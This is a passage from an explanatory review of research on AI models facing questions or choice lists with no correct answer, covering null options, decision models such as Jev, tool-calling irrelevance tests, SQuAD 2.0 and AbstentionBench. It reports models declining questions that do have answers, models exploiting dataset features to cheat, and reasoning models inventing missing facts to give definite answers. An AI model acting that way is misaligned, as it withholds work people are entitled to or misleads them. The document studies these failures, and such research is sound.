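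*When No Answer Is Correct*, the study of video questions mentioned at the start, separates the two. Its main test replaced the right answer with a null option. The models usually gave the null option a probability near zero, and they were about as confident in the wrong options they chose as in their choices on the original questions. The softmax formula allowed the null option a high probability, since it was on the list, but the models gave it too low a logit.

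The study also compared ways of letting models report the problem. The table shows how often they reported it on Video-MME, a set of questions about videos.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Null option listed | "None" allowed in the instructions | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9% | 33.9% | 43.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.0% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 0.7% |
| InternVL3 8B | 66.4% | 11.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

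Models were more likely to choose the null option on questions they had originally answered correctly, with odds 2.7 to 5.5 times as high, depending on the model. An odds ratio of 3 would mean, for example, choosing it on 25% of those questions and 10% of the others. Knowing the answer therefore helps, but even then models usually failed to choose the null option when the right answer had been deleted.

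Giving Gemma 3 12B 16 different video frames instead of 8 lowered its detection rate from 24.5% to 18.4% when the instructions allowed "none", although more frames generally raised accuracy on the original questions. Repeating the last of the 8 frames until there were 16 lowered detection only to 23.3%, so the longer input explains little of the decline. The researchers suggest that extra visual detail makes it easier to match something in the video to one of the remaining options. Detection was also lower for most models on questions about the order and timing of events, where the wrong options were closer in meaning to the deleted answer.

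Asking models to check each option against the video before answering worked better. Qwen3-VL then chose the null option 48.2% of the time, up from 17.4%. The check also lowered its accuracy on the original questions from 67.0% to 63.9% and lengthened its average reply from about 8 tokens to more than 1,000. Without a null option or permission to say "none", the model still reported only 4.4% of the deleted answers.

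### Newer models

Two studies from late 2026 tested more recent models. Kim and Jung found that when the right answer to a mathematics question is deleted, these models pick a wrong option far less often than the small model GPT-4.1-nano. The table's last column covers only questions that a model had solved in every run before the deletion.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Wrong option chosen, all questions | Wrong option chosen, reliably solved questions |
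|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |

These conditions are favourable because the models could reason first, the subject was mathematics, and the models had instructions to abstain if no option was valid. The models' accuracy on the original questions was unrelated to how often they chose a wrong option after the right one was removed. Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.0 Flash on the original questions but chose a wrong option twice as often.

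In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about long passages. They grouped five questions about the same passage, combined all 20 options into one list, and asked the model to match each question with an answer. Then they deleted the right answers to two of the questions. The list still included the other options for those two questions and plausible answers to the other three. They also asked the same questions one at a time, with a null option or with an instruction that allowed "none". The table shows how often models answered a question whose right answer was missing.

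| Model | Null option listed | "None" allowed in the instructions | Combined list, "none" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.2% | 30.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.3% | 57.5% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2% | 77.7% | 99.3% |

Eltahir and colleagues turned reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, so these models might do better in normal use. Even under these conditions, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent model, detected most deletions. But when a null option was listed, it also declined 18.0% of the questions that still had a right answer, and with the combined list it declined 20.3%. A test in which every right answer is missing would not reveal this problem, and a model that always abstained would get a perfect score.

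Gemini 3.8 Flash's performance also depended on the subject. With combined lists, it answered 38% of the questions that had no right answer on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 54% on a set of medical questions with images. A low error rate on one subject is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on another.

### Students and eyewitnesses

People make similar mistakes. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which average examination scores fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was the right answer. Feng and colleagues cite a later study of psychology students, in which making it the right answer drew both strong and weak students towards wrong options. Góral and colleagues gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and 3 without a right option. On average, participants answered 26.5 of the ordinary questions correctly and noticed 2.02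 of the 3 others. Most participants noticed either all three or none. Fourteen noticed none, and at least 29 must have noticed all three for the average to be 2.02.

Eyewitnesses face the same task when the police show them a line-up without the culprit. They often pick someone when they should pick nobody. In 1984 the psychologist Gary Wells proposed that witnesses compare the people in the line-up and choose the one who looks most like the culprit. This resembles the hypothesis that language models choose the least incorrect option. In both cases, comparing the options always identifies a best one, even if none is right, so a separate judgement is needed to tell whether that option is wrong.

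### Failure to notice or test habits

A model that rarely chooses "none of the above" may have failed to detect that the right answer was removed, or it may have learned that this option is seldom right. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that the option is common in exams but tends not to be the correct answer. A tendency to avoid it would explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 9%, since a model that failed to detect the removal and picked at random among all the options would choose "none of the above" about a quarter of the time.

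Habits can also make a model choose the null option too often. Raman and colleagues hid the questions and showed only the options, including a null option that was right 25% of the time. Reasoning models chose it 56% of the time and other models 30%. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question and the null option as the usual answer to such questions. They could not have detected that an answer was missing without seeing the questions.

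The wording of the instructions also matters. When Kim and Jung told Gemini 3.0 Flash only that wrong answers lose points, it chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the reliably solved questions. When they told it to abstain if no option was valid, the rate fell to 9.1%. The questions and options were the same, so an inability to detect the deletion cannot fully explain the higher rate.

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from the usual 1 point to 2 barely changed the rate of wrong choices for any of the six models in this comparison. A right answer earned 4 points and abstaining earned none. With the 1-point penalty, by the same reasoning as in Chow's rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining if the chosen option has more than a 20% chance of being right. Abstaining was always best once the right answer had been deleted, but a model that still gave its option a 30% chance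 of being right would have had good reason to answer. With the 2-point penalty, the threshold rises to 33%, so that model should abstain. Either the models' probabilities were rarely between the two thresholds, or the models did not use the scoring rule to decide.

Training to follow instructions may also suppress objections. When told to reply only with "A" or "B" to additions where neither option was right, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected or gave the correct sum in 99% of cases, while the instruction-trained version did so in 16%. But further training does not always lower this rate. For DeepSeekMath-7B, it fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, then rose to 100% after training on human preferences. Góral and colleagues count an unlisted correct sum as a success, so a base model could score well by calculating the sum and ignoring the options.

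A correct choice of the null option can be misleading too. A model whose answer for the capital of Australia is Auckland will choose "none of the above" if Auckland is not among the options. This counts as correct when Canberra has been deleted, but the model would have given the same response with Canberra on the list. Kim and Jung ask the original question first, which makes it possible to exclude such cases.

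## Tests of models that choose options or tools for other software

Since September 2026, companies have sold decision models, which make choices for other software instead of writing text. A program sends the model a description of a situation, an instruction and a list of choices, and gets back a probability for each choice, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. The program then acts on the probabilities, for example by sending a customer's message to the refunds department if "refund" has a probability above 0.8. Often no person looks at the list, so nobody notices if the right choice is missing.

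*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three of these models: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI, and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI ("Luna" below). OpenAI recommends setting thresholds of this kind, and Liquid AI describes its models' probabilities as calibrated.

Researchers outside the companies have mostly studied Jev. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent the model 346,009 requests for less than $10, so developers can afford to use it for large numbers of routine decisions. Jev answers three types of question: Choice selects one of up to 255 options, Score places something on an ordered scale, and Noul gives the probability that a statement is true.

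### Jev's confidence score

For a Choice question, Jev returns a confidence score along with the probabilities. With K options and a highest probability of p_max, the formula is

confidence = (K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1)

The confidence score is 0 when all options have the same probability and 1 when one option has all of it. He, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* that, for a fixed set of options, this score only rescales the highest probability. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, give the example of probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which have the same confidence (0.4) as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

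The score therefore adds no information about whether any option fits. The museum's three passages had a top share of 0.665 for the question about opening hours and for the one about dogs, although no passage answered the question about dogs. Jev's formula would give a confidence of 0.50 for both. The score also depends on the number of options, since a highest probability of 0.5 becomes a confidence of 0 with two options and 0.44 with ten. In the results below, confidence means the highest probability itself.

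### Lists without a right choice

Munot used three datasets. In MetaTool, the model picks software tools for a user's request. In HotpotQA, it picks the passages that support the answer to a question. In ECtHR, it reads the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and picks which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the state violated.

Munot created lists without a right choice by leaving out every correct tool or passage. These lists held either random choices from elsewhere in the dataset or the wrong choices that came with the question. The legal dataset needed no deletions, because 153 of its 1,000 test cases violate none of the ten articles. Munot sent the lists once without a null option and, for most types of list, again with "none of the above" added. Each cell gives the results for Jev, d1 and Luna in that order.

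| Choices on the list | Mean confidence, no null option | Null option chosen when listed |
|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 0.78, 0.74, 0.79 | 95%, 98%, 93% |
| Random passages | 0.58, 0.49, 0.71 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| The request's own wrong tools | 0.80, 0.77, 0.78 | – |
| The question's own wrong passages | 0.61, 0.67, 0.65 | 84%, 88%, 79% |
| Legal articles, none violated | 0.83, 0.87, 0.87 | 37%, 7%, 17% |

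On average, the models gave one of the ten legal articles a probability of more than 0.8, whereas an even split would give each 0.1. Many programs would act on a score that high. With random tools, the models' confidence was 0.74 to 0.79, which is hardly more reassuring because a random tool usually has nothing to do with the request.

A null option almost solved the problem for random choices. It worked less well for passages that belonged to the question, and it usually failed for the legal cases.

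The legal result is harder to interpret than the others. A model that picks an article when none applies may have failed to account for that possibility, or it may have accounted for it and misjudged the case. The facts always come from a complaint to the court, and 847 of the 1,000 cases involve a violation of at least one article, so predicting a violation is usually correct. The low rates therefore reflect both failures to detect a missing answer and ordinary legal errors.

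### Why the same probabilities can be well calibrated

Deußer and colleagues found Jev's Choice probabilities well calibrated. They grouped answers by confidence and measured the average difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Over 279,925 answers from 22 standard datasets, the difference was 2.8 percentage points. For individual datasets, it ranged from under 1 point on school science questions to 28 points on a set of messages with unreliable emotion labels.

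This is consistent with Munot's results, because nearly all the questions in these datasets have a right option on the list. The legal dataset shows both results for the same models and the same ten articles. On the 655 cases with exactly one violated article, Munot found a calibration error of 1 to 3 points. On the cases with no violated article, confidence was 0.83 to 0.87 and every answer was wrong.

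If a developer tested the 655 cases and the 153 cases together, without a null option, confidence would exceed accuracy by about 16 points (153 × 0.85 / 808). The models' probabilities are roughly right when one of the articles applies, so they measure selection uncertainty but not the chance that none does.

Averages can also hide errors on questions that do have a right option. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The first must be at least as likely. Jev was right in all 500 responses to a famous version of this problem and wrong in all 500 responses to an adapted version, where it gave the wrong answer an average probability of about 97%. A good average on standard tests therefore does not guarantee reliable probabilities for the questions a particular program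 sends.

### Null options in more realistic tasks

One of the standard datasets, CLINC150, does test for a missing answer. It contains requests to a virtual assistant, and the model assigns each one to one of 150 known purposes or to an "out of scope" option. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev chose this option for 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests, and was right 94.1% of the time when it chose it. Jev was also well calibrated, with an error of 2.5 points. The list of answers is complete because every request fits either a known purpose or the extra option.

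He and colleagues tested a similar option on patient records. Doctors who recruit patients for a clinical trial have to distinguish a condition that a patient does not meet from one that the record lacks the information to judge. The models could therefore answer "met", "not met" or "insufficient information", and one dataset added "not applicable". One question asked about a patient's visual symptoms before admission, but the record described only the current examination. Jev correctly chose "insufficient information", while Qwen Flash, a language model that writes its answers as text, chose "not met".

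The table shows the results when the models received all the questions about one record together. Recall is the share of unsettled questions that a model marked "insufficient", and precision is the share of its "insufficient" answers that were right.

| Dataset | Jev recall | Jev precision | Qwen Flash recall | Qwen Flash precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT | 67.5% | 64.6% | 49.0% | 81.5% |
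| MIMIC-III | 56.3% | 88.9% | 9.9% | 87.5% |
| MIMIC-IV | 96.7% | 46.0% | 83.3% | 51.0% |

Jev detected more of the unsettled questions in every dataset, but on TrialGPT it also gave many more false alarms. The MIMIC-IV figures are the least informative because all 30 unsettled questions were about the same heart measurement. Even with an option for missing information, Jev chose another answer for more than 40% of the unsettled MIMIC-III questions.

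Letting Qwen Flash reason before answering did not solve this. In a separate comparison, reasoning raised the number of correct answers on TrialGPT by 19 overall, but the model lost 6 of its correct "insufficient" answers. On MIMIC-IV, it gained one correct answer overall but lost 5 correct "insufficient" ones.

### What Luna's refusals are worth

Luna sometimes refuses a request and returns no probabilities, while Jev and d1 answered every request in Munot's tests. Luna refused 46% of lists of random choices (14,420 of 31,435), 5.3% of lists that contained only copies of a right choice, and 0.6% of yes/no questions.

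The refusals seem related to the lack of a fitting choice. Munot resent one refused request seven times, with one change each time. Luna answered when Munot changed the question to one that a passage fitted. It also answered the original question when Munot added a fitting passage or a null option to the list. This test covers only one request, but its results match the overall rates.

About a third of the random lists already had a null option. If Luna refused only lists without one, it refused 67% of those lists, so the signal may be stronger than the 46% suggests.

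Luna is much worse at refusing lists with no right choice when the wrong choices are plausible. Munot's tests included 12,887 lists that had no null option and held only the wrong choices from the original question. Luna refused 3,792 lists in a larger group that includes these, so it answered at least 71% of the 12,887. When it answered, it was as confident as the other models.

A refusal also comes without a reason, so a program can't tell whether the right choice is missing or something else went wrong. Suppose one list in ten has no right choice, and Luna refuses 46% of these lists and 5.3% of the others. Out of 1,000 lists, it would refuse 46 that lack a right choice and 48 that have one. A refusal is a good reason to have a person check the list, but a program should not treat it as proof that the right choice is missing, or treat an answer as proof that one exists.

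### Low probabilities are not a reliable warning either

A choice with a low probability may still be right if the list has several right choices, because they have to share the total. For MetaTool requests that needed two tools, Jev gave the lower-ranked of the two an average probability of only 0.11. When Munot removed the higher-ranked tool, the other's probability rose to 0.71.

The change resembles the softmax arithmetic for the invented list of Australian cities. For lists where the remaining choices had a combined probability of at least 0.1, dividing each choice's probability by that total predicted an average of 0.77 for the second tool. Jev gave it an average of 0.72, so its new probabilities were close to a simple rescaling of the old ones, but not identical.

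The models don't split the total evenly among the right choices, even when those choices are identical. Munot sent lists of five copies of the same right choice, which differed only in a random name. In one list, Luna gave the first copy 0.82 and the others between 0.02 and 0.09. Across the three datasets, d1 and Luna selected the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers. A threshold of 0.25, which TypeSafe uses in an example, would usually reject four right choices in such a list.

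Asking a separate yes/no question about each choice avoids this division, much like the separate sigmoids described earlier. But the probabilities can be too low for every choice. One HotpotQA question is whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and answering it requires two passages, each giving one player's date of birth. When Munot asked whether each passage supports the answer, no model gave either passage a probability above 0.5. A program that takes low probabilities for every passage to mean that the answer is missing would have given up on a question it could answer. When asked whether each passage answers *part* of the question, all three models gave both passages more than 0.5, although Luna also gave 0.50 to a useless one.

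Probabilities from yes/no questions can also be too high. When Deußer and colleagues asked Jev about many labels for each text, its average probability of "yes" was 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. Adjusting the thresholds with 1,000 labelled examples raised the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75 on a set of contract clauses with eight types of unfair term. A developer who asks separate questions therefore needs labelled examples to set the threshold for rejection.

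### Whether a third value lies behind "true" and "false"

Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, argues that Jev's two-option probabilities hide a third possibility. The evidence comes from 365 questions with known exact probabilities. For example, if a collection has 800 objects called "zor" and 200 called "nif", the right probability for the statement "The sampled object is a zor" is 0.8.

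Porcedda asked Jev each question as a Choice between "true" and "false", as a Noul, and as a Score with ten levels from "completely false" to "completely true". Overlap is 1 minus the absolute difference between Jev's probability and the correct one, so a perfect answer scores 1. The average overlap was 0.764 for Choice, 0.886 for Score and 0.918 for Noul. With Choice, Jev gave "true" much too high a probability, especially when the correct probability was 0.5 or more.

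Porcedda's explanation is that Jev divides its probability between true (T), false (F) and uncertain (U), and that Choice then leaves out U and rescales the other two:

P(true in Choice) = T / (T + F) = T / (1 − U)

None of these three values is visible, so Porcedda estimates them from the Score answer. If m is the average Score level on a scale from 0 to 1, then

T = m

U = m^0.530 × (1 − m)^1.011

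and F is the rest. With m = 0.4, U is 0.367 and F is 0.233, so Choice should give "true" a probability of 0.400 / 0.633 = 0.632. Reading the curve backwards turns a Choice probability of 0.632 into a corrected one of 0.400. Alternatively, a program can keep U and treat the probability as an interval from T to T + U, here 0.400 to 0.767.

These versions can lead to different actions. Suppose a wrong action costs 100 and asking a person costs 45. With a probability of 0.632, acting as if the statement is true has the lowest expected cost, 36.8. With a probability of 0.400, acting as if it is false has the lowest expected cost, 40. With the interval from 0.400 to 0.767, the worst-case expected cost is 60 for the first action and 76.7 for the second, so a program that minimizes worst-case cost would ask a person.

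| Version of the Choice answer | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.764 |
| Corrected probability | 0.880 |
| Interval | 0.931 |

The correction is useful, but it is weak evidence for a hidden third value. Porcedda chose the shape of the curve and fitted its two exponents to the Choice answers. The fit explains 83% of the variation in those answers, which shows that Score and Choice have a regular, curved relationship, but a simple tendency to favour "true" would also produce such a relationship. Porcedda also rejects the hypothesis that U is zero, but within this model that only confirms that the relationship is curved.

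The formula can also give a statement and its opposite different values of U, which is strange for a measure of ignorance because someone who is unsure about one should be equally unsure about the other. If the chance of rain is 20%, "It will rain" has m = 0.2 and U = 0.34, while "It will stay dry" has m = 0.8 and U = 0.17. The values differ because the formula takes all of U from the probability of "false", as a correction for a bias towards "true" would.

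The interval's higher score is also unsurprising, because an interval scores 1 whenever it contains the right probability. An interval from 0 to 1 would always score 1. Porcedda's intervals are 0.292 wide on average, and the lower end alone scores about 0.88, so extending it upwards can only raise the score. The corrected probability allows a fairer comparison, and it scores 0.880, below the plain Noul answer's 0.918.

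Even if Jev represents a third value, "uncertain" is not the same as "no answer". Every question in the test has an exact probability, and either "true" or "false" will be right. An 80% chance of drawing a zor leaves the outcome uncertain, but the question and the list are complete. Porcedda presents the model as a description of Jev's answers, not as proof of how Jev works inside.

### Tool calling when no offered tool fits

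Language models can operate other software by calling functions, such as one that looks up the weather or transfers money. The model receives descriptions of the available functions and writes a call with the necessary details. Unlike a decision model without a null option, it can always decline to call a function by replying in ordinary text.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of function calling, includes an irrelevance test with 240 requests. Each request comes with a single function that can't fulfil it, so the model should make no call. For example, a request might ask for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, when the only function offered calculates body mass index from weight and height.

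Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, report that leading models from early 2026 responded correctly in 80.2% of cases on average, and open-source models in 62.5%. Newer models may do better. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested eight small open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on 240 requests that no available function could fulfil. The number of requests on which a model still called a function ranged from 37 to 215. Because a model could pass this test by never calling any function, they combined it with requests that a function can fulfil.

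They did this to test whether a model's probabilities can flag calls it should not have made. Their best basic score was the probability of the whole call. It separated right from wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.77 on requests that the offered function could fulfil. The AUROC rose to 0.81 when they added the calls from the irrelevance test, which are all wrong, so the added calls must have been somewhat easier to flag than ordinary mistakes.

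This result is better than the decision models' confidence would suggest. The difference fits the theory, because declining is an alternative to making a call, whereas Jev's shares only compare the listed choices.

Drawing ten answers and measuring how much they differed worked less well, with an AUROC of 0.76. On requests that a function could fulfil, the models gave their tokens an average probability of 0.97, so repeated answers were often the same. Declining the least certain 30% of calls raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points in the tests that included irrelevant functions, but some of the declined calls were right.

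### Useless tools with matching input fields

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, found a more specific reason for needless calls, which is that a request can supply values for all of a function's input fields even when the function can't answer it. In one example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only function checks sales of Nintendo Switch games, but the request supplies values for both of its fields, title and region.

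They built 5,050 such pairs and compared them with requests paired with random functions. They also made versions with up to four more fields and added the matching details to the requests. The table shows how often five small open models started a call.

| Model | Random function | Matching fields | Four more matching fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
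| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

To test whether the fields cause the calls, the researchers replaced one matching field with an unrelated one. In the example, a field for including extra game content would replace the region field. In the version with one added field, this lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 53.4% to 23.2%. The function was equally useless before and after the change, so the match between details and fields must have caused many of the calls.

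Similar wording alone cannot explain the results, although a matching function does share more words with the request. Liu and colleagues tested this by moving details from the fields into the function's description. For example, a function that recommended sandals and had a field for the user's sex became one that recommended men's sandals. This made the descriptions more similar to the requests, but the models made fewer calls.

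The decision models showed the same pattern: they nearly always chose the null option over random choices but often failed to choose it when the wrong choices suited the question. In both cases, a test with random alternatives mainly measures whether a model can detect that a choice is unrelated. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier irrelevance tests have this weakness because they mostly pair requests with random functions. The criticism probably applies less to the Berkeley items, since even the best of Ye and colleagues' models made a needless call on 15% of them, far above the rates for random functions in the table.

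On a smaller sample, reasoning before the call lowered the rate from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B, which is still high. Qwen3-32B made more needless calls than any of the smaller Qwen3 models in the version with one added field. The tests did not include frontier models, which may be better at noticing what a function is for.

The wording of the prompt had mixed effects. An instruction to point out when no tool can be used lowered the rate by 11 percentage points on average across the five models. But when the researchers showed Qwen3-8B a complete example of a correct refusal, including the definition of the useless function, its rate for the original pairs rose from 30.4% to 63.7%. A short description of the same kind of case barely changed the rate (30.5%). Liu and colleagues suggest that the complete example raised the rate because it showed the model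 another request whose details fitted a function's fields.

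## Benchmarks of questions that have no answer

Early reading comprehension tests had the same weakness as tool-calling tests with random functions, because a system can easily spot an unanswerable question that has little to do with the passage. The SQuAD 2.0 dataset was an attempt to write harder unanswerable questions.

In SQuAD 1.1, the predecessor of SQuAD 2.0, every passage contained the answer, and the system had to mark it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argue in *Know What You Don't Know* that a system could do this by picking the words that seemed most related to the question, without checking that they answered it. SQuAD 1.1 therefore tested only uncertainty about which answer is right.

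### Questions written to look answerable

Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions about passages that do not answer them. Each question had to refer to something in the passage, and the passage had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The workers also saw existing answerable questions about the same passage, which encouraged them to write in the same style. For example, one passage mentions an unnamed whaling treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the 1937 treaty was called, and a careless reader will give the name of the act.

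The researchers checked 100 of these questions. In 65, a detail conflicted with the passage because of a negation, an antonym, a swapped name or number, or a similar change. In 24, the passage didn't include the information needed to answer, and 4 set a condition that nothing in the passage met. The remaining 7 did have an answer, so some of the labels are wrong.

The main score is again called F1, but here it measures word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. On an unanswerable question, a system gets full marks if it abstains and none otherwise. The best of three systems scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 but 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, because 48.9% of the test questions had no answer.

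Ways of making unanswerable questions that took less work produced much easier tests. The same system scored 67.6 on the comparable part of SQuAD 2.0, but 83.0 when the researchers paired questions with another paragraph of the same article and 89.6 when a program swapped words in the questions. About half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answer that the crowdworker had noted, so these plausible answers were a large part of the difficulty.

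### How BERT chose between a span and no answer

BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018, came much closer to human scores. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, treat "no answer" as one more span of text that the model can select:

1. BERT reads the question and passage together and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. Training adds two more vectors, one for the start of an answer and one for the end. Multiplying a token's vector by each of them gives the token a start score and an end score.
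3. The score of a span is the start score of its first token plus the end score of its last.
4. Every input begins with a special token that is not part of the text. For unanswerable questions, training treats this token as both the start and the end of the right answer, so its two scores add up to the score of the null span.
5. The system answers only if the best real span beats the null span by more than a threshold τ. The researchers chose the τ that gave the highest F1 on a separate set of questions, the development set.

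The table applies this to the question about the treaty, with invented scores.

| Span | Start score | End score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald Eagle Protection Act | 3.1 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Migratory Bird Conservation Act | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Null span | 2.8 | 2.7 | 5.5 |

With τ = 0, the system would answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act", because 6.0 is more than 5.5. With τ = 0.7, that answer would need a score above 6.2, so the system would report that there is no answer.

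A threshold of about this size makes sense even for a well-calibrated model. A third of the training questions have no answer, compared with half of the development questions, so the odds that a question has no answer are twice as high in the development set. Because the scores are logits, adding the logarithm of 2, or 0.69, to the null span's score corrects for this difference.

The null span's logit is trained, so the training data must include examples in which "no answer" is correct. SQuAD 2.0 supplied 43,498 such examples. BERT scored 83.1 on that benchmark, 5.1 points above the best earlier system and 6.4 below people.

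### Why passing the human score did not settle the matter

On Stanford's public leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, the first system to beat the human score is dated 20 March 2019, less than ten months after the first entries. It combined several BERT-based models and scored 89.474, compared with 89.452 for people. The top score, from June 2021, is 93.2. The human score came from crowdworkers asked to spend about a minute on each question, so careful readers could score higher.

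A larger problem is that a system can learn habits that suit this dataset without learning to check for an answer. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT models on five datasets, all with some unanswerable questions. When a question shared more words with its passage, more of the models answered it correctly if it had an answer, but fewer recognized it as unanswerable if it didn't. The models seem to have treated shared words, which suggest that a passage is relevant, as a sign that an answer exists. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) also reports Yatskar's finding that many of the unanswerable questions have recognizable features, such as jumbled combinations of names, that make them relatively easy. The paper warns that such features can help a model cheat.

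Sen and Saffari's SQuAD 2.0 model normally scored 75.6, and it still scored 49.5 when they deleted every question. Half of the test questions had no answer, so a model that always abstained would have scored 50.1, and abstaining is a sensible response to a blank question. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model hardly needed to read the questions, and mainly shows how many points a system can earn by always abstaining.

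The skill also transferred poorly. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 48.7 on Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, while a model trained on Natural Questions scored 73.5. The gap includes ordinary wrong answers as well as failures to notice that an answer was missing.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, distinguished switching to a wrong answer from wrongly abstaining. They added a misleading sentence to passages that contained the answer and tested two versions of RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. The version trained on SQuAD 1.1, which could not abstain, changed from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of the questions. The version trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so on only 8.0%, but on another 20.5% it changed from a right answer to "unanswerable".

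When the researchers removed the option to give no answer, the SQuAD 2.0 version scored 75.1 on the altered passages and the other version scored 70.5. Training on unanswerable questions had made the model better at choosing between spans, but one irrelevant sentence often made it wrongly predict that no answer existed.

### From one label to several reasons

SQuAD 2.0 gives every unanswerable question the same label. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) objected that a system might need to respond differently to different kinds of unanswerable question. It examined 100 unanswerable items from Natural Questions and found that 20 were not questions, such as a search for a Mariah Carey tour, and 4 were vague. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions in six languages. Some rested on a false premise, while others had an answer on the web but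 not in the article provided. The second kind resembles a multiple-choice question with the right option deleted, and a better search would solve it.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta, combines many such cases in one benchmark. It includes 17 existing datasets and three new ones made by removing the background information from mathematics and science questions. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions, some of which a model should answer and some of which it should not. The table lists the benchmark's six reasons for not answering, with invented examples.

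| Reason | Example | Why a definite answer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many planets have life on them? | Nobody knows |
| False premise | In what year did Sydney become the capital of Australia? | It never did |
| Stale | Who won yesterday's match? | The event came after the model's training |
| Subjective | Is Sydney nicer than Melbourne? | It depends on the person |
| Underspecified context | They worked for 12 hours. How much chocolate did they make? | The problem does not give the rate |
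| Underspecified intent | When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | It depends on the country |

Only some of these involve uncertainty about whether an answer exists. The question about the match has a right answer that the model has not learned. The question about the film has a different right answer for each country, and it is unclear which one the user wants. The benchmark still counts abstention as correct in all six cases.

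### Model size and training to reason

The main comparison included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and open models from four families. It measured recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall.

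These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current models abstain. The comparisons between models and training methods are more useful.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of training for reasoning by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, where such training usually raises accuracy. They often invented the missing information and then solved the completed problem.

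Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions. It did not improve abstention on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and made it worse on another. Results for different reasoning settings of o1 were mixed, so the effect may not hold for every reasoning model.

Some of the written reasoning expressed doubt before the model gave a definite answer. A later section examines whether models also contain hidden information about unsolvable questions. An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision, so part of the problem is what models do by default.

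The Tülu 3 models help locate the cause because their developers released a version after each stage of training. The first two stages, which used example replies and then human preferences, generally raised recall, but the first stage sharply lowered it on questions with missing context. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, lowered recall. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such rewards push models towards definite answers. If every training problem has a solution and only the solution earns a reward, a model never gains by abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a partial reward for falling back. A later section covers this kind of training and its effect on AbstentionBench scores.

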